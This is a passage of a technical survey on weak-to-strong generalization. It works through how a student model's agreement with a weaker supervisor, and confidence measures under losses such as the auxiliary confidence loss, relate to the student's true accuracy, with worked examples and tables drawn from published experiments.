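For W = 0.7 and G = 0.8, the student's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows the range for other levels of agreement with the same supervisor.

| Agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
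|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When agreement is at least W, the student's accuracy lies within W plus or minus the rate of disagreement. Very high agreement therefore gives a narrow range, but it also means the student is only about as accurate as its supervisor. A student that is much more accurate than its supervisor must often disagree with it, which makes the range wide. Uncertainty about W widens the range further. For example, if the developer knows only that W is between 0.65 and 0.75, an agreement of 0.8 allows accuracies from 0.45 to 0.95.

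With more than two classes, the upper limit stays the same and the lower limit becomes G + W − 1, or zero if that is negative.

Some theoretical work implies that students should be near the top of this range. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a family of results, which Charikar and colleagues began in 2024, of the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε)

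If "error" means the share of wrong answers and the remainder ε is zero, a student with W = 0.7 and G = 0.8 has an error of at most 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Its accuracy is then 0.9, the highest possible, and every disagreement is a correction. But these results concern measures such as squared error, so applying them to counts of right and wrong answers is only an analogy. They also often assume that the student can represent the true answers exactly, as the 2025 paper points out. A developer without true labels can't tell how large ε is.

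### Random mistakes and learnable mistakes

Whether a student repeats a mistake depends largely on whether the student can predict it. Two supervisors might both be right 70% of the time on a two-way task where every item has a definite answer.

The first supervisor makes errors at random. Nothing about an item indicates whether its label is wrong, so the best prediction of the label is always the true answer, which matches the label with probability 0.7. An ideal student gets every item right, with a confidence of 0.7. The second supervisor makes errors that follow a rule, such as misjudging every message that contains a double negative. An ideal student learns the rule and predicts every weak label correctly, with a confidence of 1, but it gives the true answer only 70% of the time.

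Both students are perfectly calibrated to the weak labels. The student that is always right has an average confidence (AC) of 0.7 and agrees with the weak labels 70% of the time. The student that is right 70% of the time has an AC of 1 and always agrees with them.

The first student can succeed even if the supervisor's mistakes are unevenly spread. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which the best classifier for noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. In the simple case here, the supervisor only has to be right more often than wrong on every kind of item the student can tell apart. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time on half the items and 60% on the other half, an ideal student is still right on all of them.

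If the supervisor is usually wrong on some recognizable kind of item, the student ends up wrong on all such items, and it can become less accurate than its supervisor. Two cases can therefore look the same to a developer, even one who knows that W is 0.7. Suppose that in both, half the messages are short and half are long. The student always agrees with the supervisor on the short ones, with a confidence of 1, and agrees 60% of the time on the long ones, with a confidence of 0.6.

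- In the first case, the supervisor is right on every short message but wrong on 60% of the long ones. The student learns the more common answer, which is the wrong one, and so gets every long message wrong. Its accuracy is 0.5.
- In the second case, the supervisor is wrong on 40% of the long messages at random, and the student gets all of these messages right. The supervisor is also wrong on a fifth of the short messages, by a rule that the student has learned. The student's accuracy is 0.9.

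In both cases W is 0.7, and agreement and AC are 0.8. Every confidence is also the same in both, so no threshold or adjustment based on confidence can distinguish the two cases. Their accuracies are the lowest and highest the range allows.

Burns and colleagues used synthetic supervisors to test the effect of different kinds of mistake. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a GPT-4-family model of intermediate size computes for SciQ's science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used more, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisors, and it agreed with their labels much more often than the labels were correct. Agreement did not reach 100%, probably because the training data was limited and the training method slightly discouraged an exact fit.

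They then replaced these labels with true labels, some of which they flipped at random to keep the same accuracy. This time the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's before the flips, which suggests that the student removed the random mistakes and kept the learnable ones.

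Results for fine-tuned language models also varied widely with the kind of mistake in the labels. On several language datasets, Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with the same error rate but put the mistakes in different places, such as on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the items where a strong model was least confident. Students quickly learned the mistakes on long prompts. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training, without the later decline that a real weak model's labels tend to cause.

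In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. Such a student has almost exactly its supervisor's accuracy, and its agreement with the supervisor is close to 1.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of linear regression, describes a similar split. It finds that the student takes on all of the supervisor's error in the patterns it learns, and filters out much of the supervisor's random variation in the patterns it doesn't learn. The supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to which errors the student will inherit.

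### What unlabelled data leaves open

Li and Cai make this precise for squared error and a student that is linear in its labels. They show that the supervisor's mistakes affect the student's error only through what the student learns from them. If the student keeps only the part of the labels it can represent, the size of the supervisor's error does not determine the student's error. Under mild conditions, the student's error can be anywhere between what it would have been with true labels and that amount plus the supervisor's whole error.

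Their impossibility result, mentioned in the first section, rests on a small example. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. One supervisor gives the label 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. The true answer is either ½u + v or −½u − v.

- If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's error is 1.5u + z, with an average square of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student's error is 1.5u + z − v, with an average square of 4.25. The student has lost v, which was useful information, and is worse than its supervisor.
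- If the truth is −½u − v, the supervisor's error is 2.5u + z + 2v, with an average square of 11.25. The student's is 2.5u + z + v, with an average square of 8.25. Here v had the wrong sign in the supervisor's labels, so the student gains by dropping it.

The inputs, the weak labels and the student are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot tell whether the student has discarded information or errors from the labels, even by training more students on the same labels.

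The theorem covers students such as a linear layer on top of a frozen model, trained with fixed settings, and applies only approximately to fine-tuning a whole network. All of the paper's experiments are synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show the same pattern. The example of short and long messages does not rely on squared error or a linear student, so the basic obstacle also exists for ordinary classification. It remains unclear how often real supervisors and students come close to such cases.

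### Soft labels

On the language and reward-modelling tasks, Burns and colleagues trained students on soft labels (the supervisor's probabilities). The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the student's probability for each answer equals the average probability that the supervisor gives it on similar items. If a student fits its soft labels well, AC therefore equals the average probability that the supervisor gives to the student's answers, and it no longer has to equal G.

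AC can be correct even when the student only imitates its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.7 to its preferred answer on every item and is right on 70% of them, so it is calibrated to the truth. A student that imitates it exactly also has a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7, so AC estimates its accuracy correctly. But the student has learned nothing beyond what its supervisor knew, and its PGR is zero. ATC and DoC do worse here if the developer anchors them on the supervisor's preferred answers, because the student always agrees with those answers and the estimate is 1.

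Now suppose that the student can recognize the true answer but has no way to predict which items the supervisor gets wrong. Take the items whose true answer is "yes". The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on 70% of them and 0.3 on the other 30%. To the student these items look alike, so it learns the average:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The student answers "yes" to all of them with a confidence of 0.58 and is always right, so average confidence (AC) underestimates the student's accuracy by 42 points. AC is also below the supervisor's average confidence, so a developer who compared the two would conclude that the student had become worse.

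The four ideal students below all have a supervisor that is 70% accurate. When the reference and new items come from the same distribution, ATC and DoC return the values in the agreement column.

| Labels and what the student learns | Accuracy | Agreement | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, random mistakes removed | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hard labels, mistakes learned as a rule | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
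| Soft labels, calibrated supervisor imitated exactly | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Soft labels, random mistakes averaged out | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.58 |

AC matches the student's accuracy only in the third row, where the student has no more information than its supervisor. A calibrated supervisor's probabilities are correct on average given the information the supervisor has. When the student's answers contain further information about the truth, those probabilities are too low for the answers the student has corrected. So the more a student improves on a calibrated supervisor, the more AC tends to underestimate the student's accuracy.

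Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so this case is realistic for supervisors like theirs. If the supervisor is calibrated on the items in question, its average confidence is an estimate of W, which the developer can combine with agreement to find the range of possible accuracies. This works only if the supervisor stays calibrated on new items.

### How many mistakes real students repeat

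In the measurements so far, the share of mistakes that students repeat seems to vary too much for an easy correction to the formula.

Burns and colleagues found high agreement after plain training on weak labels, on all three kinds of task and at every model size. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to imitate and trained without early stopping. This is probably because one pretrained model has difficulty fitting another's mistakes when fine-tuning data is limited.

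Larger students repeat fewer of the weak labels' mistakes, so their agreement with those labels overstates their accuracy by less, or understates it by more. Comparing students of different sizes by agreement therefore favours the smaller student.

More recent experiments allow a rough estimate of the error-copying rate. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students from 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the two-way language tasks, using a loss that also rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of test items, strong models trained on true labels were right on 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2%.

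The supervisors were therefore wrong on 20.8% of items. The models trained on true labels were right on about half of these, or 10.0% of all items, and wrong on the other 10.8%. The weakly trained students got 71.9% of the first group right and about 12% of the second, so they corrected roughly 41% of the supervisors' mistakes and repeated 59%. Agreement would then be about 4 points above accuracy. This estimate is approximate because it combines averages over 180 training runs, and the error in a single run could be quite different.

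Many of those repeated mistakes probably did not come from imitation. The models trained on true labels also made about 52% of the supervisors' mistakes, without ever seeing a weak label. Some items are difficult or misleading for both models. The formula counts every shared mistake, whatever its cause, so a developer cannot bring a0 to zero just by preventing imitation.

Goel and colleagues also found that, on training items, the students corrected only 56% of the mistakes that a model trained on true labels would avoid, compared with 71.9% on test items. Agreement on training items is therefore a worse guide than agreement on held-out items, because it includes more copied mistakes.

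Uzunoğlu and colleagues' results show that the error can also be large in the other direction. Their supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 52.6% accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, and they trained students of several sizes on its unfiltered labels. They did not report agreement, but G can be at most W + (1 − A), because a student can agree with its supervisor only on items where the supervisor is right or the student is wrong. The table shows this limit for their accuracies, in percentage points.

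| Student | Accuracy | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible G − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 93.4 | +34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 78.6 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 74.1 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 68.8 | −15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 66.6 | −19.4 |

For the three largest students, agreement with the supervisor must be lower than accuracy. The largest student repeated at most about 30% of the supervisor's mistakes, and its agreement understates its accuracy by at least 19 points. It probably repeated so few because it already answered 79.4% of the questions correctly before any training, while the supervisor was wrong almost half the time.

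In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, the supervisors were much closer to their students in ability, and at the start were more accurate by an average of 4.1 points. The two sets of results suggest that agreement is more likely to be too low when the student is far ahead of its supervisor, and too high when the two are close. This pattern is tentative because the two groups also used different tasks, models and training methods.

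Future students may share many of their supervisors' mistakes, for two reasons. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. If that trend continues, a strong student and a fairly strong supervisor may make many of the same mistakes even if the student doesn't imitate the supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn that their students were poor at imitating weak models, but a superhuman model may be very good at predicting what a person would say. It could then agree closely with human labels because it had learned people's mistakes.

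## Reading the estimates after training with a confidence loss

Plain training on weak labels rewards a student for copying its supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. This gave their best results on the language tasks. But the loss also raises the student's confidence by design, so a developer who uses that confidence to estimate accuracy is partly measuring the effect of the loss.

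### How the loss works

In a two-way task, let f be the student's probability for "yes" and w the supervisor's. The auxiliary confidence loss keeps the usual cross-entropy but replaces the weak label w with a mixture:

target = (1 − α)·w + α·h

Here h is the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much of the target comes from the student. If α is 0.75, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, and f is above the threshold, then the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. The training step pushes the student towards a fairly confident "yes", even though the supervisor's answer was "no".

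The threshold is the median of the student's probabilities in the current batch, so exactly half the items get h = 1. This uses the fact that the two classes are equally common. This threshold made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

The weight α starts at zero and rises linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The warm-up matters because the student's first predictions on a new task may be little better than guesses, and a large α early on would reinforce them.

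Implementations differ in ways that affect the student's confidence. The code that Burns and colleagues released sets the threshold so that the share of items hardened to "yes" equals the supervisor's average probability for "yes", which also suits unbalanced classes. By default, α rises to only 0.05 during a warm-up over the first 10% of training, then jumps to 0.5. The original formula hardens every prediction and uses the threshold only to choose between "yes" and "no". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* instead describes the threshold as a test of whether a prediction is confident enough to harden.

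### What it does for accuracy

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. It also had little effect or did some harm on datasets where the supervisor and student were close in size, or where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

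Burns and colleagues found that agreement with the supervisor fell significantly, mostly because the students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. The formula in the previous section implies that those students repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' mistakes.

The students also overfitted less. When the gap between models was large, stopping at the highest true accuracy instead of the best match to the weak labels added about 15 points of PGR with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. A perfect accuracy estimate would therefore help less in deciding when to stop.

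Students whose prompts contained the supervisor's opinion still performed poorly after training with the confidence loss. Their average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

Later results are more mixed. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that the original study also found little effect at about this scale.

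Lang and colleagues compared several losses using Qwen-14B as the student. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the sections below explain the product and reverse KL losses.

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss | Product loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 66.3 |
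| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 82.5 |

With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy by 4.3 points on SciQ and lowered it by 3.7 on BoolQ, where the student ended up worse than its supervisor. The size gap between the models was the same in both cases, so a large gap does not guarantee a benefit. On BoolQ, the student trained without the confidence loss was barely better than its supervisor, so its own predictions were probably too unreliable to be worth reinforcing.

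### Average confidence under the loss

Suppose the student fits its target exactly and its hardened prediction is always the same as its answer. Its confidence in an item is then α plus (1 − α) times the probability that the supervisor gives to the student's answer. Let m be the average of that probability over all items. Then

AC = α + (1 − α)·m

After plain training on soft labels, a perfectly fitted student has an AC of m. The confidence loss adds α(1 − m) to this. With α = 0.75 and m = 0.65, AC rises from 0.65 to about 0.91.

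Accuracy does not appear in the formula. For example, suppose a supervisor gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 on every item and is right on 80% of them. A student that agrees with it on 75% of items has m = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, which gives an AC of 0.91. By the limits in the previous section, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95.

The previous section compared four ideal students whose supervisor is right 70% of the time. If their answers stay the same, training with the confidence loss at α = 0.75 changes their average confidence as follows:

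| Labels and what the student learns | Accuracy | AC, plain training | AC, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, random mistakes removed | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Hard labels, mistakes learned as a rule | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft labels, calibrated supervisor imitated exactly | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Soft labels, random mistakes averaged out | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

AC becomes a better estimate for the two students that are always right, but only because the loss raises every student's confidence. The third student's AC, the only one that was correct before, is now 23 points too high.

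A developer who knows α can solve the formula to get m = (AC − α)/(1 − α). But m is only the supervisor's average probability for the student's answers, and the developer could compute it directly if the supervisor can label the items. Solving for m also multiplies any error in the formula by four when α = 0.75.

### Answers that sustain themselves

The supervisor's probability for the student's answer can't be negative, so an exactly fitted student's confidence is never below α. For the largest students, α is 0.75, so their confidence is 0.75 even when the supervisor gives their answer zero probability.

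When α is above 0.5, training can also reinforce whichever answer the student already favours. Suppose α is 0.75, the threshold is 0.5 and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2. If the student starts with a probability of 0.6 for "yes", its target is 0.80, and it becomes more confident in "yes". If it starts at 0.4, its target for "yes" is only 0.05, and it moves towards a confidence of 0.95 in "no". The final confidence is high in both cases, but the answer depends on which side of the threshold the student was on when α became large.

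The warm-up determines how long the weak label can change the answer. If the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.2 to the student's answer, the target for that answer is above 0.5 once α passes 0.375. On the original schedule for the largest students, α reaches 0.375 after 10% of training. After about 13%, when α passes 0.5, the target favours the student's current answer whatever the supervisor's label is.

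The confidence loss is useful if the pretrained model already knows the task and the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. The student's early answers are then mostly right, and the loss keeps the supervisor's mistakes from overwriting them. But the loss preserves early mistakes equally well, and you can't tell from the student's final confidence whether a preserved answer is right.

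### Difference of confidences

DoC uses only the change in average confidence, so the constant α cancels:

estimate = A_R + (1 − α)(m_U − m_R)

Here m_R and m_U are the values of m on the reference set and the new items. If m falls from 0.80 to 0.60 after plain training, DoC lowers its estimate by 20 points. At α = 0.75, the same drop in m lowers average confidence only from 0.95 to 0.90, so DoC lowers its estimate by 5 points. If accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.65, DoC's estimate would be 0.80.

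Uniform temperature sharpening hardly affected DoC in the earlier worked example, but the confidence loss shrinks every change in m by the same factor. Guillory and colleagues' regression version of DoC could learn to multiply the change by four to correct for this, but fitting it requires several datasets with true labels.

The DoC estimate can even move in the wrong direction. The supervisor's support for the student's answers falls when the student gets worse, but also when the supervisor makes more mistakes that the student corrects. In the second case, the estimate falls although the student's accuracy may have stayed the same or risen.

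### Average thresholded confidence

ATC still works after uniform sharpening on a two-way task because the items keep the same order of confidence, but the confidence loss changes that order. In an exactly fitted student, confidence increases with the supervisor's probability for the student's answer. At α = 0.75, every answer that agrees with the supervisor has a confidence of at least 0.875, and every answer that disagrees has a lower confidence. ATC counts the least confident answers as errors, so the first it counts are those to which the supervisor gives the lowest probability.

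The student's confidence could be lowest on items where the supervisor is confidently wrong and the student is right. These may be the answers the developer used a stronger model to get.

Suppose a developer has 100 reference items with true labels. The student agrees with the supervisor on 80 items and disagrees on 20. It is right on 80% of each group, so A_R is 0.80. The supervisor always gives its top answer a probability of 0.8. At α = 0.75, the student's confidence is 0.95 when it agrees with the supervisor and 0.80 when it disagrees.

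ATC sets its threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 so that the number of answers below it matches the 20 errors. It therefore counts all 20 overruling answers as wrong, although 16 are right, and all 80 agreeing answers as right, although 16 are wrong. The 16 mistakes in each group cancel, so ATC's accuracy estimate is exact on the reference set.

On a new batch, the student's answer differs from the supervisor's on 40% of items. The student's average confidence is 0.92 on the reference set and 0.89 on the new batch. The table shows the three estimates for two possible explanations of the change.

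| Case | True accuracy | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student is still right on 80% of the items where it overrules | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| The student is right on only 30% of the items where it overrules | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

In both cases, the student is still right on 80% of the items where it agrees with the supervisor. In the first case, the supervisor's accuracy has fallen from 68% to 56%, and the student has corrected the additional mistakes. DoC's estimate is close because it barely changes, while ATC's is 20 points too low. In the second case, the supervisor's accuracy has risen to 76% and the student's has fallen. ATC's estimate is exact, and DoC's is 17 points too high. The student's confidences are the same in both cases, so the developer could not tell from the estimates which one to trust.

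If the reference set has weak labels instead of true ones, ATC estimates how often the student agrees with its supervisor, not how often it is correct. Because agreeing and overruling answers are separated in confidence, the items below ATC's threshold are exactly those on which student and supervisor disagree. ATC therefore gives the student's exact rate of agreement with the supervisor on any new batch, as long as the student fits its targets on the new items too.

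### Where real students depart from this

These results assume that the student fits its targets exactly on both training items and new items. Fine-tuning is usually too short to achieve this. Burns and colleagues trained on the language data for two passes and stopped where the student best matched held-out weak labels. A real student's confidence may therefore be well below its target, and below α.

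The warm-up also changes the target during training. With m fixed at 0.65, the ideal AC rises from 0.65 when α is zero to 0.74 when α is 0.25, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.75. Actual confidence will lag behind these values, but a developer comparing early checkpoints should expect AC to rise even if no answer changes.

The batch median causes another departure, because it need not be 0.5. If the median is 0.7, a student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 answers "yes", but the loss hardens this prediction to "no". The auxiliary term then pushes against the student's own answer. If s is the share of hardened predictions that match the student's answers, the formula becomes

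AC = α·s + (1 − α)·m

This happens even when the student answers "yes" to exactly half the items in the dataset. Random batches of 32, the size used in the original experiments, usually contain slightly more of one answer than the other. On average, about 2.2 of the 32 items, or 7%, end up on the wrong side of the median. With α = 0.75 and m = 0.65, this lowers the ideal AC from 0.91 to 0.86.

An item near the median can be hardened to "yes" in one batch and "no" in another. If the two happen equally often and the supervisor's probability for "yes" is also 0.5, the item's average target is 0.5, so confidence can be below α on borderline items even after long training. EleutherAI used the median of the student's last 32 predictions, which will vary in much the same way.

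If the supervisor can label held-out items, a developer can test how closely a student follows the ideal formula, because AC, α and m are all known. A close match would show that the student's average confidence reflects the loss and the supervisor's support, but not whether the answers are right.

### Other ways to reward certainty

Several other losses also encourage certainty, but they treat disagreement with the supervisor differently. One of them replaces the hardened prediction with the student's own probability. EleutherAI shows that the auxiliary term then becomes a penalty on the entropy of the student's prediction, which is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at full certainty:

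loss = (1 − α)·CE(w, f) + α·H(f)

CE(w, f) is the cross-entropy with the weak label, and H(f) is the entropy of the student's prediction. The entropy term works only if the training step accounts for how the target changes with the student's prediction. If the code treats the target as fixed, the student already matches it and the term has no effect.

To find where the student settles, write p for its confidence and v for the supervisor's probability for the same answer. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

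(1 − α)(p − v) = α·p(1 − p)·log(p / (1 − p))

At α = 0.75 and v = 0.65, the solution is a confidence of about 0.97, higher than the 0.91 from the hardened version. But the entropy penalty protects answers less than the hardened version does when the supervisor strongly disagrees with them. If v is below about 0.13, the equation has no solution that favors the student's answer, so enough training reverses the answer.

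Burns and colleagues also tried an entropy loss and a squared loss, −(p − 0.5)², which is lower the further p is from 0.5. (Their printed entropy formula has the wrong sign, since minimizing it would push probabilities towards 0.5.) Both losses helped in early experiments that trained only a linear layer on a frozen model. They generally did worse than the hardened version when the whole model was fine-tuned, and they did badly when the classes were very unbalanced or the method did not rebalance them.

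The product loss sets the student's target by multiplying its probability for each class by the supervisor's and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For two classes, this multiplies the student's odds by the supervisor's odds. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.65 and the student starts at 0.5, the first target is 0.65. Each time the student reaches the target, the target rises, first to 0.78, then to 0.87, then to 0.92. It keeps rising toward 1, so the student's confidence depends on how long training lasts.

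With enough training, the product loss also reverses every answer that the supervisor opposes. A student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 would switch from "no" to "yes" after four such rounds. In early experiments, the product loss did better than plain training on two language tasks but poorly compared with the hardened version. Burns and colleagues also tried the geometric mean of the two probabilities. As expected, it gave no boost, because a student that fits the geometric mean exactly ends up with the supervisor's own probability, just as in plain training.

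Ordinary cross-entropy averages the negative logarithm of the student's probabilities, weighted by the supervisor's, and reverse cross-entropy swaps the two. For two classes, where f and w are the student's and supervisor's probabilities for the same class, the derivative of the reverse loss with respect to f is log((1 − w)/w), which does not depend on f. The loss therefore keeps falling until the student assigns probability 1 to whichever class the supervisor gives the higher probability.

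Reverse KL is reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. Subtracting the entropy removes the push towards certainty, so the loss is lowest when the student's probability equals the supervisor's. Reverse KL gives a different result from plain training only when items that look alike to the student have different weak labels. The student then learns the average of the supervisor's probabilities under plain training, and the average of their log-odds under reverse KL.

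Suppose the true answer is always "yes", and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on 70% of items and 0.05 on the rest. A student that can't tell these items apart answers "yes" every time and is always right, but its confidence is 0.68 after plain training and 0.76 after training with reverse KL.

The table shows where an ideal student's confidence settles for a single item with a fixed weak label. The columns give the supervisor's probability for the student's initial answer. "Reversed" means the student eventually switches to the supervisor's answer.

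| Loss | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.65 | reversed | reversed |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Entropy penalty, α = 0.5 | 0.87 | reversed | reversed |
| Entropy penalty, α = 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.91 | reversed |
| Squared loss, weight 1 | 0.74 | reversed | reversed |
| Product loss | approaches 1 | reversed | reversed |
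| Reverse cross-entropy | approaches 1 | reversed | reversed |
| Reverse KL | 0.65 | reversed | reversed |

Only the hardened loss keeps the student's answer in all three columns. This may be why it did best in the original experiments, although none of those students trained for long enough to reach these values.

### The case for a certain student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives a theoretical argument for certainty. It measures the student and the supervisor by their cross-entropy with the truth, averaged over the data and the randomness in training, and proves that

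student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − R + H + ε

R is the reverse cross-entropy between supervisor and student, H is the student's average entropy, and ε is a remainder. If R and ε stay the same, a lower H gives a better guarantee. The paper notes that the auxiliary confidence loss lowers H. Its plain-language summary says larger and more confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors.

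A developer cannot use this inequality in reverse to infer accuracy from confidence, because R and ε change as a student becomes more certain. The remainder includes the distance between the student's log-probabilities and an average of the supervisor's. This distance grows without limit as the student approaches certainty, and the remainder can stay small only if the student's probabilities also approach the truth. The inequality therefore holds for students that are certain, whether they are right or wrong.

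Raising a student's confidence above its accuracy, without improving its answers, increases its cross-entropy with the true labels. For example, if a student is right on 80% of items and equally confident on all of them, its cross-entropy is 0.50 at a confidence of 0.80, 0.64 at 0.95 and 0.93 at 0.99. A confidence loss can therefore help only by changing which answers the student learns.

In the paper's experiments on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, training with the auxiliary confidence loss produced more accurate students than plain training for all six pairs of models, by up to 1.7 points. On CAI-Harmless, a similar dataset about harmlessness, it did so for only one of the six pairs. The comparison slightly favours the confidence loss, because the paper reports that method's best result over several settings.

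Reverse cross-entropy likewise produced improvements for all six pairs on the first of these two datasets and one pair on the second. But on ImageNet, its accuracy was 17 points lower than that of plain training for one student and 12 points lower for another.

The main advantage of reverse cross-entropy is with uncertain supervisors. The researchers moved the weak labels towards 0.5 without changing which answer they favoured, so that a label of 1 became 0.5005 in the most extreme test. Accuracy fell rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high with reverse cross-entropy, because only the favoured answer determines where the reverse loss is lowest. An ideal student's confidence therefore does not reflect the supervisor's doubt.

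The paper's method uses reverse cross-entropy for the 5% to 30% of items with the least confident weak labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Either this method or a weighted sum of the two losses had the highest accuracy in all 17 comparisons, with one tie. But if a student fitted the combined targets exactly, it would be most certain on the items where the supervisor was least certain, so ATC would treat those items as the most likely to be correct.

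### More accurate and harder to measure

Reducing the student's imitation of its supervisor is a good reason to use a confidence loss, and the possible improvement is substantial when a large student has a much weaker supervisor. A developer might reasonably accept a less informative confidence score to get a more accurate student, but it is difficult to find out whether the gain in accuracy justifies the less informative score.

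The results from Lang and colleagues show why we can't settle this from AC. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, students trained with the confidence loss reached 82.2% accuracy on SciQ and 62.2% on BoolQ. Lang and colleagues did not report average confidence, but they say α is usually 0.5. If m were 0.65 on both tasks, an ideal student's AC would be 0.83 on both. That would nearly match the accuracy on SciQ but be 20 points too high on BoolQ.

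AC would also be higher with the confidence loss than with plain training on both tasks, since the loss adds α(1 − m) to AC if the answers stay the same. A developer who chose by AC would therefore use the confidence loss on both, which would raise accuracy on SciQ but lower it on BoolQ. Choosing between two values of α by AC has the same problem, because the larger value gives a higher AC for the same answers.

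Comparing students trained with the same α removes this bias but not the one from the previous section. A higher AC then means that the supervisor supports the student's answers more, possibly only because the student copies more of the supervisor's mistakes. Differences between students are also multiplied by 1 − α. At α = 0.75, a 10-point difference in the supervisor's support becomes a 2.5-point difference in AC, which incomplete training or the batch median could hide.

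## How far confidence and accuracy part in trained models

The two previous sections derived what AC, ATC and DoC measure for ideal students, but the evidence for real students is indirect. No published study appears to have computed any of these estimates for a weakly supervised student and compared it with the student's true accuracy. Yao and colleagues came closest by measuring the ECE of such students, which is an upper bound on AC's error. Researchers have also compared confidence with accuracy in image classifiers and language models trained in other ways without true labels, and some found very large gaps.

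### Small students with small supervisors

Yao and colleagues start from a theorem about marginal calibration error. To compute this error, take the probability that a model gives to one class, compare it with how often the class is true at that probability, average the gap over all items, and add up the results for every class. With two classes, the total is twice the ECE, if one groups the items by their probability of "yes". Let d be the average KL divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ. According to the theorem, the marginal calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most

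2·√(1 − exp(−d))

This limit is loose even for a student that imitates its supervisor closely. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.70 and the student gives it 0.63, d is about 0.01. The formula then gives a limit of 0.20, or 0.10 in terms of ECE. If the supervisor's ECE is 0.05, the student's could be as high as 0.15, so AC could be wrong by 15 points. At d = 0.1, the ECEs could differ by as much as 0.31.

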